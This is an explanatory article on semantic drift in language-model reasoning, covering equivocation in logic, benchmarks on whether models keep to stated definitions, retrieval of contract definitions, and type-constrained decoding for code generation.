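# Formal specifications, types and definitions as safeguards against semantic drift in language-model reasoning

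## What semantic drift is and what is proposed against it

Semantic drift is an unannounced change, during reasoning, in what a term, premise or commitment means or requires. People are prone to it, and so are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A word's meaning can change between the question and the fifth step of that reasoning with nothing in the text to mark where, even when each sentence follows smoothly from the one before.

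The plainest case of semantic drift is what logicians have long called equivocation, in which an argument uses a term twice with two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives the familiar example of an argument that death is happiness because each is "the end of life". The phrase means the point where life stops when applied to death and life's purpose when applied to happiness, but the repeated wording hides the change. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on fallacies, specifies in its definition that the meaning changes "without warning". A writer who announces a new sense for a word also changes its meaning, but readers can then check what still follows.

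Equivocation applies only to terms, but premises can drift too. For example, someone might start from a rule that allows refunds for 30 days after delivery and end up counting the 30 days from the date of purchase.

### One word with two meanings

A stock syllogism serves to show what a formal language can do about this:

- Only man is rational.
- No woman is a man.
- So no woman is rational.

Fallacy Files' *Ambiguous Middle Term* analyzes a version of the argument in which both premises are true only if "man" changes meaning between them. The word has to mean humanity in the first premise and an adult male in the second. If it means humanity in both, the second premise is false because women are human. If it means an adult male in both, the first premise is false because women are rational.

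First-order logic is a formal language of predicates, variables, connectives and the quantifiers "all" and "some". Write R(x) for "x is rational", W(x) for "x is a woman" and M(x) for "x is a man". "Only man is rational" means that everything rational is a man, so the argument becomes:

- ∀x (R(x) → M(x))
- ∀x (W(x) → ¬M(x))
- therefore ∀x (W(x) → ¬R(x))

The signs stand for "for all", "if … then" and "not". This argument is valid, meaning that no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. By the second line, no woman is a man. If a woman were rational, she would be a man by the first line, so it follows that no woman is rational. Logicians call this valid form Camestres.

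Now give each sense its own symbol, H(x) for "x is human" and M(x) for "x is an adult male":

- ∀x (R(x) → H(x))
- ∀x (W(x) → ¬M(x))
- therefore ∀x (W(x) → ¬R(x))

The conclusion no longer follows. In a world whose only inhabitant is a woman who is human, rational and not male, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument has four terms where the form allows three, and nothing in it connects H with M. Repairing it would require the premise that every human is male, which nobody would accept once it was written out.

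The logic exposed the shift because the translator had already noticed that "man" had two senses and had assigned a symbol to each. If a translator goes by spelling and writes M in both premises, a mechanical checker will certify the argument as valid. That result is correct for the formulas, but no single reading of M makes both premises true, and the checker cannot determine this from the formulas alone. It could help further only if someone also supplied a fact such as "some woman is rational". It could then report that this fact contradicts the premises written with M, but not which sentence is wrong.

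### Four troubles called drift

Researchers have used "semantic drift" for at least three different problems, and "drift" with another adjective for a fourth. The figures they report are not comparable.

In work on question answering in the 2010s, semantic drift meant the tendency of a chain of facts to wander off topic. Systems of that period tried to answer exam questions by linking sentences that shared words into a chain from the question to the answer. Jansen (2018), in *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs*, measured how often such links are useful by chance. The study took 14 elementary science questions and paired sentences that shared a noun, verb or adjective, where one sentence also shared words with the question and the other with the answer. It then rated by hand how likely each sentence was to help explain the answer, making 9,784 judgments in total. Both sentences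 were highly useful in 3.0% of pairs from two study guides and 0.04% of pairs from Simple Wikipedia. Even a collection of sentences compiled to explain questions of this kind reached only 13.4%. For chains of four facts, Jansen extrapolated odds of about 1 in 187,000 for the study guides and 1 in 17 million for Simple Wikipedia.

These rates are for blind word-matching. They measure how hard the search was, not how well any system performed it, and today's language models do not assemble answers in this way. One of Jansen's examples remains more relevant than the rates. In it, a chain about how plants grow goes off topic when "seed" changes meaning and the chain picks up a sentence about seed funding for a company.

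By 2024 the name had moved to text generation. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, used it for text that starts out true and turns false as it lengthens. They had Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, write 500 biographies in the style of Wikipedia. An automatic pipeline split each one into single facts and marked every fact as supported or unsupported by a reference source. Their drift score tries every point k at which one could cut a list of N facts in two, leaving a minimum number on each side, and keeps the best:

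score = max over k of ½ × (share of the first k facts with support + share of the remaining N − k facts without support)

In their worked figure, the best cut comes after eight facts. The score is 0.83, the average of the share of facts before the cut that are supported (0.88) and the share after it that are unsupported (0.78). A text with all its true facts first and all its false ones last would score 1. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78, or 0.80 excluding biographies that were entirely right or entirely wrong. That average probably overstates the effect, because the score uses the best cut and so even a shuffled list will tend to score above 0.5. Their comparison with random reorderings of the same facts gives a safer figure, with more than 40% of the biographies showing a significant separation. Smaller Llama 2 models and GPT-4 had similar average scores. All of these models are now several generations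 old.

Stopping each biography at its drift point would have raised the share of correct facts from about 45% to 82%, but locating that point requires already knowing which facts are true. This finding is about truth more than meaning, since a biography can drift into false claims while every word keeps its meaning. Definitions and types do not prevent that kind of error.

The two remaining uses are recent. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, uses "satisfiable drift" for the loss of earlier commitments. For example, a scheduling tool confirms that Bob is not scheduled for Tuesday, keeps a consistent record, and then returns a timetable with Bob on Tuesday. The other use, in work on formal mathematics, is again called "semantic drift" and refers to a change in meaning during translation into the formal language. Mohammad and Sheikh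 (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the term for a formal theorem that a program accepts, and can often prove, although it differs from the theorem in the source. *FormalScience* (2026) uses it in the same way for physics problems that lose part of their content in translation.

Lost commitments and mistranslations are semantic drift in the strict sense, because what a statement requires has changed without notice. Reasoning chains that go off topic count only where a word's meaning has changed, as with "seed". Declining accuracy over a long text does not count.

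### Misread premises and the trouble with measuring distance

A model can misread a premise before it starts reasoning. *SIFT* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "10 dollars per kilo", which a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, might read as a total of 10 dollars. The model would then answer 10 dollars for three kilos instead of 30, even if all its later arithmetic was correct. This is semantic drift in a premise, which Zeng and colleagues call "factual drift" and distinguish from faulty logic.

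Their remedy has the model write the conditions and the question on a short list, called a Sticker. The model then answers twice, once from the list alone and once from the list and the original question. If the answers differ, it revises the list and tries again. With this procedure, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, rose from 78.33% to 85.67% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. They averaged ten runs because the set is so small. The gain is only indirect evidence about drift, because extra attempts and extra text can raise accuracy for other reasons. Two answers based on the same misreading will also agree, so the comparison won't catch it. The list can also omit a premise. In one of their examples, a download stops 40% of the way through and has to restart from the beginning, but the model's list left out the 40%, which is needed to work out the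 total time.

The usual tool for measuring such changes is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, give reason to distrust this measure. They took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and had a model replace ordinary words with obscure technical ones, up to ten times per problem. One problem is to count the segments in a string, where a segment is a run of "non-space characters". The model changed "characters" to "glyphs", then to "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes". Ismailov and Asanova then measured how far three reasoning models' explanations for the edited problems were from their explanations for the starting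 versions. By their account, readers notice a difference once the distance passes about 0.30. More than half of the explanations that had moved that far still came with code that passed the tests.

Those tests were written for the original, unedited problem, so a pass does not show that the code was right. It shows that the program still did the old task while the explanation used the vocabulary of the new one. Ismailov and Asanova concede that some edited problems may have remained compatible with the old tests. In the segments problem, one model restated the definition with "morphemes" in parentheses after "characters", as if the two were the same thing, and its code still split the string at spaces. Even without a change of task, hiding the function's name raised the median distance from 0 to roughly 0.24, before any jargon had appeared.

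The measure can also miss a change that matters. Replacing "max" with "min" in a problem reverses the task but leaves nearly every word unchanged. When Ismailov and Asanova made such swaps with function names visible, only 54% of the programs stopped passing the old tests. That figure includes ordinary failures, since the models failed about 8 to 15% of the problems before any edit.

*LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how reliably models reason, gives an example of a still smaller edit. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car. Replacing "car" with "vehicle" removes that implication, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. *LGMT* therefore edits the logical formula, using laws that preserve its meaning, and translates the result back into words only at the end, so the remaining risk lies in that translation. The "man" syllogism has no difference in wording to measure,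 because the word is the same in both premises and only its consequences differ.

### What logic and programming offer

In the seventeenth century, Leibniz hoped to settle arguments by notation. He imagined a universal writing in which people could "calculate in every sort of matter", in a passage quoted in *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012). His motto for disputes, according to the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, was *Calculemus* (let us calculate). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* credits Frege with inventing modern quantificational logic. Frege thought that Leibniz had underestimated the difficulties. In his 1878 preface to *Begriffsschrift*, he wanted a notation that would expose any presupposition that "tries to sneak in unnoticed". He compared it to a microscope, which is better than the eye where science needs sharp resolution but useless for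 everything else.

Current tools are narrower than Leibniz's plan, and different tools guard against different changes. The simplest is a stipulated definition, which gives a word one meaning within a text and is meant to stop drift in terms. If the syllogism had opened with "by 'man' I mean a human being", a reader could have replaced "man" with its definition in the second premise and found "no woman is a human being". But someone has to make that substitution, and the definition does not prevent the writer from slipping back into the everyday sense later in the text.

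Definitions can be written in ordinary prose, but the other tools need a formal language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) describes such a language as a set of expressions with a grammar and a semantics that gives every well-formed expression a precise and unambiguous meaning. Formal languages can usually express less than prose, so translating prose into one may lose part of its meaning.

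A type is a label on an expression that determines which operations can be applied to it. Type checking mechanically tests whether every operation receives arguments of the types it requires. Types are meant to prevent things of one category from being treated as things of another. If the 10 in "10 dollars per kilo" is labeled as dollars per kilo, a checker will reject any step that adds it to a sum in dollars. If the model has already misread the phrase and labeled the 10 as plain dollars, the checker will not detect the error. In the argument about death and happiness, an event and a purpose could have different types, and the inference would fail. The "man" syllogism would normally pass, because both senses of the word apply to individual people and so have the same type.

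Ordinary language also gives little help with choosing the labels. *KELPS* (2025), a system that translates mathematics into several formal languages, attributes type errors to numbers in prose often belonging to several types at once. For example, 2 is both a natural number and a real number, and the surrounding sentence may not show which the author meant. Developers can run a type check on finished text or use constrained decoding, which at each step of the model's writing excludes tokens that would break a grammar or type rule.

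A formal specification states in a formal language the conditions a result must satisfy. It is meant to stop drift in the task. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, the specification might require that the result be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. A program that returns the smallest number fails on any list with two different numbers, however good its explanation sounds. But if whoever wrote the specification misread the task, a program based on the same misreading passes.

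A solver is a program, such as Z3, that decides or tries to decide whether a set of formulas is satisfiable, meaning that all of them can be true together. An argument is valid if its premises and the denial of its conclusion are unsatisfiable together, so a solver can test the argument by checking that set. For the "man" syllogism, the set is unsatisfiable with one symbol but satisfiable with two, and in the second case the solver can supply a rational woman as the counterexample. Solvers are meant to stop conclusions that do not follow and premises that contradict one another. They can also guard commitments if the system keeps a ledger, an explicit record of the constraints accepted so far in a conversation, and tests each new answer against it. Testing the ledger alone would not have helped with Bob's timetable, because "Bob is not on Tuesday" is consistent by itself.

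A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. It is meant to stop drift between the steps of a long argument, because a defined symbol keeps its definition and the assistant rejects any step that depends on another meaning. Drift can still enter when a person or, increasingly, a language model translates the theorem from natural language, a task that researchers call autoformalization when a program does it. A translation is faithful if it states what its source states, but Lean cannot check this because it has no access to the source. It checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so it can accept the provable but different theorems that Mohammad and Sheikh describe. If a translator gives "man" a single symbol, for example, Lean can accept a valid proof, from the two premises, that no woman is rational.

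## Stated definitions and whether models keep to them

A stipulated definition can stop a word from drifting only if it settles every use of the word, a criterion logicians call eliminability. It can also do harm if it brings in a claim about the world along with the meaning, which the criterion of conservativeness rules out. Logicians usually credit both criteria to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, although Rafal Urbaniak, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, holds that Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz stated them first.

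### Two tests of a definition

A definition meets the criterion of eliminability if a reader can turn every sentence containing the new term into an equivalent sentence without it. Suppose that a shop's only definition of "large order" is the line "any order over $100 is a large order". Write O(x) for "x is over $100" and L(x) for "x is large", and the line becomes:

- ∀x (O(x) → L(x))

A $150 order is therefore large, but the line leaves open whether a $60 order is. Nobody can rewrite "this order is not large" in the old vocabulary, and two employees could both obey the line while using the word differently. The definition needs "if and only if", which logicians write as ↔:

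- ∀x (L(x) ↔ O(x))

A definition is conservative if adding it lets us prove nothing new using only the terms we already had. "Let 'Vulcan' name the planet that orbits between Mercury and the Sun" is not conservative, because it implies that such a planet exists. That claim can be stated without the word "Vulcan", and it needs astronomical evidence. An argument that starts from this definition assumes that the planet exists without stating it as a premise.

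The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives an example of an illegitimate definition, in which "x is G" means "x is greater than y and less than 10". The definition doesn't specify y. If it holds for every y, then 5 is G (taking y as 3) and also not G (taking y as 7), and anything follows from that contradiction. Contracts can contain the same mistake. If "late" means "after the grace period" and no clause gives the length of that period, one paragraph can assume 10 days and the next 30.

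Not every useful definition meets both criteria. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a name introduced by pointing, as in "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". The language may have had no other way to refer to that insect. A stipulated definition need not match earlier usage, whereas an explication keeps a word's central uses and stipulates the rest.

Both criteria apply to the definition's text, so a language model can still misuse a word whose definition meets them. The model may never receive the definition, may receive it but still use the word's usual meaning, or may follow it for a while and then stop. These failures need different remedies, but the wrong final answer looks much the same in each case.

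### Definitions overridden by habit

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 submissions. One winner, Redefine, has 1,244 short items. A typical item gives the instruction "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the possible answers. People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

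In every series, the smallest model beat chance and the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model did no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more heavily on what they learned in training when the prompt contradicts it. The models included GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM, and most had been trained only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions.

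That result no longer holds for the strongest models. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) reran the 1,244 items and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and its GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. When they removed the redefinition, both models went back to the usual meaning on about 98% of the items, so the definition was changing their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The items have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. Three models from two companies are also too few to show whether size still matters.

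Redefine tests a single changed meaning with one easy question. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, PLSemanticsBench. Models are given a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and must work out the final values of the variables. One version swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + subtracts, − adds, and < means "greater than". Another keeps the original operations but replaces the symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen.

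For example, a program might set n to 1 and then add 1 for as long as n < 5. Under the usual rules, n ends at 5. Under the swapped rules, < means "greater than", so the condition is false at the start, the loop never runs and n stays at 1. A model that uses the usual meaning of < will get this wrong even if it works through the loop carefully.

On short programs written by people, OpenAI's o3-mini found the right final values 100% of the time when symbols had their usual meanings, 95% when unfamiliar characters replaced them and 63% when their meanings were swapped. QwQ 32B, an open model, scored 98%, 86% and 7%. Both models could evidently apply rules to symbols they knew only from the prompt, so most of the loss under swapping came from the symbols being familiar. Thimmaiah and colleagues had already checked that models could match the formal rules with English descriptions, and most scored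 near the maximum.

Writing out intermediate reasoning did not help when the symbols' meanings were swapped. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 25% to 77% with the usual meanings and from 12% to 48% with unfamiliar characters, but with swapped meanings the score fell from 5% to 2%. The form of the rules also made a large difference for some models. On the same programs with the same swap, QwQ scored 7% when the rules broke execution into very small steps and 71% when they used a coarser notation.

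Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring 98% when meanings were swapped. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's score on Redefine suggests that newer models would do better. However, success with "π is 462" may not carry over to a whole programming language.

Repeating the definition is unlikely to fix this failure, because the model already has it. A writer can avoid the competition between meanings by choosing a new term instead of giving a common word a special meaning. If the common word has to stay in the document, a program can replace it with its definition before the model reads the text, as long as the definition is eliminable.

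### Definitions that never reach the model

Contracts and manuals usually define a term once and rely on it for many pages. Software that answers questions about them often gives a model only the few passages retrieved by a search. In Wu and Xiao's tests on commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages contained the definition the question depended on.

One contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. It answered incorrectly when given only the clause and correctly when also given the definition. The incorrect answer was consistent with the clause, and a person who had seen only that clause might have given it too. The answer drifted from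 the contract's definition, but the meaning of the term did not change within the model's own reasoning.

For their most controlled experiment, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, made up of common words with new meanings, invented words, and words that kept their ordinary meaning. They then asked four-option multiple-choice questions with and without the definitions. GPT-6 Astra, which followed nearly every definition when the prompt contained one, got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong without them, against 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for ordinary ones. Unlike an invented word, a familiar word has a plausible wrong reading. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the errors, because the invented words were the rarest of all.

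DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 of these questions under several conditions:

| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| The original definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| A paraphrase that a model wrote from the original | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation of the term | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The last row is relevant to stopping drift by asking a model to define its terms before it answers. The model was given the field but not the source when it wrote that explanation, which spoiled almost as many answers as it fixed. Such a definition may keep a model's answers consistent with each other, but it isn't based on what the contract or the trading desk meant.

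Shared wording may explain part of the gain from the original definition. The right option often shares words with the definition, and choosing the option that shares the most words with the paraphrase gave the right answer to 68.6% of a subset of the questions. Wu and Xiao therefore looked at 180 questions where this method did not help with any of the texts. The original definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4%.

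The model's behavior gave little warning that a definition was missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 229 of the 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those 229 it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. After a majority vote, 142 of the errors remained. Wu and Xiao also tested how well signals of doubt separated wrong answers from right ones. For redefined common words, disagreement among the ten attempts ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one 56% of the time, and the model's stated confidence did so 46% of the time, where chance is 50%.

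On 1,500 questions about real contracts, supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the original 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. On a separate set of 671 contract questions that focused more directly on the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2%.

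Some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions. Models drafted both the questions and the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions of each kind against the sources, both agreed with the answer key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract questions. The 1,500 contract questions also deliberately include a high share of difficult ones. On two existing contract benchmarks, adding definitions changed scores by about one point at most, so it is still unclear how often missing definitions cause errors in ordinary use.

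Missing definitions call for better retrieval. The software has to supply them unprompted, because the model seldom shows that it needs one. When Wu and Xiao added a definition for every defined term they detected, accuracy on 1,200 contract questions rose from 82.1% with retrieval alone to 88.2%. They advise keeping each definition together with its scope and its links to the clauses and exhibits it mentions. An evaluator also has to check answers against the whole document, since the wrong answer about trademarks would have passed a check against the retrieved passages.

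### Definitions followed at first and then lost

A single sentence can undo a definition that a model has accepted. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, to read one word as another, then measured which word it would put in a gap. In their running example, the model has to read "letter" as "mouse" and complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

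They next put one unconnected sentence between the instruction and the gap. "The letter eats crumbs", which follows the instruction, changed almost nothing. "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses "mouse" in the ordinary way, switched the model's preference back to "mouse". A sentence that implied the opposite substitution also reversed the preference. In a smaller run of 56 pairs, where the instruction applied "for the rest of this conversation", such reversals moved the two probabilities roughly 30 to 50 percentage points in opposite directions. Without a redefinition, the same sentences had little effect.

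In both kinds of reversal, the word that became more likely to fill the gap was the one the model had just read. Models tend to repeat recent words, and Goworek and Dubossarsky accept that this may explain part of the result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because when the model was told to read "mouse" as "letter" and the next sentence used "mouse" normally, "mouse" became less likely to fill the gap even though it had just appeared.

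Other features of the design weaken the finding further. The instruction told the model how to read a word, but the test measured which word it would write, so a model could obey the instruction and still write "mouse". The model had no chance to reason before filling the gap. The 870 pairs reuse the same 30 words, and some pairs put a verb where a noun belongs. Because the study tested only one model, the result is a reason to test current models for this failure, but not an estimate of how often they show it.

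In PLSemanticsBench, Thimmaiah and colleagues used the short human-written programs, longer ones that a model had translated from C++, and very large ones from a random code generator. The table gives the percentage of correct final values under the small-step rules, with usual, swapped and unfamiliar symbols, in that order.

| Programs | Median lines | Median steps | QwQ 32B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
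|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 | 20 | 98 / 7 / 86 | 100 / 79 / 99 | 99 / 98 / 100 |
| Translated | 106 | 180 | 82 / 4 / 63 | 95 / 65 / 90 | 94 / 87 / 93 |
| Random | 794 | 190 | 15 / 0 / 1 | 55 / 17 / 23 | 69 / 39 / 47 |

Accuracy falls even when every symbol keeps its usual meaning, so much of the decline is unrelated to definitions. The gap between usual and swapped meanings is more informative. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it grows from 1 point to 7 and then to 30, which suggests that a model can apply the new meanings consistently in a short program but not in a large one. The number of steps can't be the only cause, because the random programs produce the steepest fall but take about as many steps as the translated ones. They are, however, more than seven times as long. New symbols also help less in the random programs, where Gemini's score with them drops to 47%.

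A model's score can fall as the number of steps grows even if the model is no more likely to depart from the definition at later steps than at earlier ones. With a constant 1% chance of departing from it at each step, a model would complete 20 steps without error about 82% of the time and 180 steps about 16% of the time. Distinguishing a constant error rate from gradual forgetting would require finding the step at which each run went wrong.

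Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for complete records of the execution of the human-written programs, with every rule and every intermediate state. Only four of the 11 models got any of these records entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35% with swapped or unfamiliar symbols, and it scored 32% with the usual ones. Gemini, then, had difficulty keeping an exact record of many small steps, whatever the symbols meant. By contrast, when the rules used the coarser notation, swapping the symbols lowered o3-mini's score from 19% to 3%.

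Because a model can lose a definition partway through, something has to check later uses of the term. A reminder at the start or a test on one short question is not enough. For programs this is simple, because an ordinary interpreter can apply the altered rules at every step, which is how Thimmaiah and colleagues obtained their correct answers. Prose has no such interpreter, so a checker can help only after someone has put the relevant statements into a form it can read, for instance by declaring each predicate and its meaning before translating an argument into logic.

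## Grammar and type rules applied while the model writes

When a model writes in a formal language, constrained decoding can enforce the language's rules as each token is generated. A model may stop following a definition partway through a long program, but constrained decoding enforces its rules throughout. How much drift this can stop depends on what the rules can express.

### Removing tokens step by step

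At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary generation draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Constrained decoding alters the distribution before the draw. Write s for the text so far, p(t | s) for the model's probability of token t, and L for the set of complete texts that the rules allow. The software then does three things:

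1. It finds every token t such that s followed by t is the start of at least one text in L.
2. It masks all other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
3. It renormalizes, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum Z(s) so that they add up to 1.

A permitted token therefore ends up with this probability:

q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s)

Every step leaves at least one valid way to finish, and the model may stop only when s is itself in L, so any finished text is valid. An ordinary compiler can't determine whether a partial program can still be completed validly, because it checks whole programs and reports an unfinished one as an error.

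Masking guarantees the form of the output, but it can also change which valid text the model is likely to write. Suppose a customer's parcel never arrived, and a form's outcome field accepts only "full refund" or "no refund". Suppose also that the model starts its answer with "no" 60% of the time and "full" 40% of the time. After "no", it continues with "charge" 90% of the time and "refund" 10% of the time. After "full", it continues with "refund" 90% of the time and "reimbursement" 10% of the time.

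| Answer | Model alone | With masking | Valid whole answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| no charge | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| no refund | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| full refund | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| full reimbursement | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The mask does not change the probabilities for the first token, because both "no" and "full" can begin a permitted answer. Once the model has written "no", "refund" is the only permitted next token, so its probability rises from 10% to 100%. As a result, "no refund" appears 60% of the time instead of 6%, although it means the opposite of what the model was most likely to write. The last column shows what happens when whole answers are drawn from the model and those that the form does not accept are discarded. "Full refund" then gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

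*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives the general formulas behind the last two columns. Sampling exactly from the distribution in the last column is intractable for real grammars, so researchers have developed approximations, some of which draw many samples and correct their probabilities. Most software in everyday use only masks the tokens that the grammar doesn't allow.

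### From grammars to types

The grammars in common use are context-free, which means that each rule expands a symbol in the same way wherever the symbol occurs. Such a grammar can make brackets match but cannot record that a program declared `num` as a number ten lines earlier. This limitation matters for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, 94% of the compilation errors in their models' TypeScript programs came from failed type checks and 6% from syntax.

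In one of their examples, a model has stored a number under the name `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires a string. A semicolon at this point would break the grammar, but three other wrong continuations would not:

- `ber` would turn the name into `number`, which the program has not declared.
- `()` would call a number as if it were a function.
- `, 10)` would close the call with an argument of the wrong type.

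CodeLlama 34B, a 2023 Meta model, wrote `, 10)` without constraints, but with type rules applied it wrote `.toString()`, which turns the number into a string.

To enforce such rules, the software has to check a program before it is finished. Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program character by character and moves from state to state. Its states record the current position in the grammar, the names declared so far and their types, and any type that the current expression must have. Every state that a prefix automaton can enter has a path to an accepting state, in which the program is complete and well typed. So if at least one state remains possible after the automaton reads a token, the text so far can be completed into a valid program, and the software can keep the token.

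The difficult case is an unfinished expression that has the wrong type but could still acquire the right one. In `parseInt(num`, for example, `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes a string. The software treats types as points in a graph and operations as arrows between them, and searches for a path from the current type to the required one. Here, reading the member `toString` leads from number to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, and calling that function leads to string. Because this path exists, the software permits the characters that begin it.

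A half-written name could become any declared name that starts the same way. If `x` is a number and `xy` is a string, the expression could still have either type after the model writes `x`, so the search must start from both types.

In TypeScript, the member `valueOf` is a function that returns the value it belongs to. Functions have this member too, so a search could continue forever through functions that return functions. Mündler and colleagues stop the search when types become more complex than the start or the goal without introducing a new basic type. The search is sound because any path it finds exists, but incomplete because it can miss a path and so reject code that TypeScript would accept.

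They tested the method on two standard sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The models had to write a function from a description, translate one from Python, or repair a program that did not compile. The table gives the MBPP results, with ordinary generation before the arrow and type-constrained generation after it.

| Model | Failed to compile: writing | Translating | Repairing | Passed tests (%): writing | Translating | Repairing |
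|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 → 27 | 126 → 79 | 194 → 108 | 40.4 → 42.4 | 52.3 → 56.0 | 12.1 → 22.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 → 10 | 67 → 33 | 129 → 63 | 65.4 → 67.4 | 71.4 → 75.8 | 24.2 → 31.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20 → 7 | 37 → 22 | 71 → 32 | 70.6 → 72.1 | 83.1 → 84.4 | 39.1 → 45.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 32 → 19 | 29 → 13 | 90 → 43 | 65.4 → 67.2 | 85.9 → 89.1 | 35.1 → 43.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 80 → 41 | 126 → 54 | 157 → 76 | 42.2 → 45.6 | 55.7 → 63.3 | 15.7 → 26.6 |
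| Qwen2.5 32B | 19 → 13 | 22 → 16 | 55 → 29 | 76.3 → 76.6 | 89.6 → 90.4 | 48.0 → 54.0 |

When the models wrote functions from scratch, type constraints removed 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect grammar filter would have removed only 9% and 5%. Correctness improved much less. Most programs already compiled without the constraints, and a program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing. Across both benchmarks, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% for writing functions, 5% for translation and 37% for repair.

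Type rules occasionally fixed the logic too. Without them, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor and ended the function there, so it returned nothing if the loop found no divisor. The type rules forced the model to add another statement, and it added the correct one, `return 1`.

Because the software covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept each program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the failures with them. That is a sensible way to use the tool, but it gives the constrained condition a second attempt, which alone may explain some of these gains. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Mündler and colleagues accept that stronger models may make fewer type errors on problems this short. However, they cite evidence that on difficult tasks in Rust, a stricter language, 18% to 39% of programs by three leading models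 of the time failed to compile.

The checks slowed generation moderately, raising the median time per problem by about 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Testing the entire vocabulary at each step exceeded a five-minute limit on every problem, so Mündler and colleagues instead drew one token, tested it, and drew again only if it failed. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time.

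### When the rules cover only part of the language

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six models with the same type-checking software but kept the constraints on for every program, and the advantage disappeared. On HumanEval at a low temperature, a setting that favors the most probable tokens, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. Gemma 2 2B fell from 35.7% to 32.0%. Across three temperatures, unconstrained generation was significantly better in all but two comparisons, which showed no clear difference.

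The two studies probably got opposite results because they handled unsupported TypeScript features differently. Mündler and colleagues did not apply the constraints to programs that use such features, and counted them as successes if they compiled. In the later study, the software blocked these programs halfway through. It does not support imports, programmer-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the program. The software rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that TypeScript accepted.

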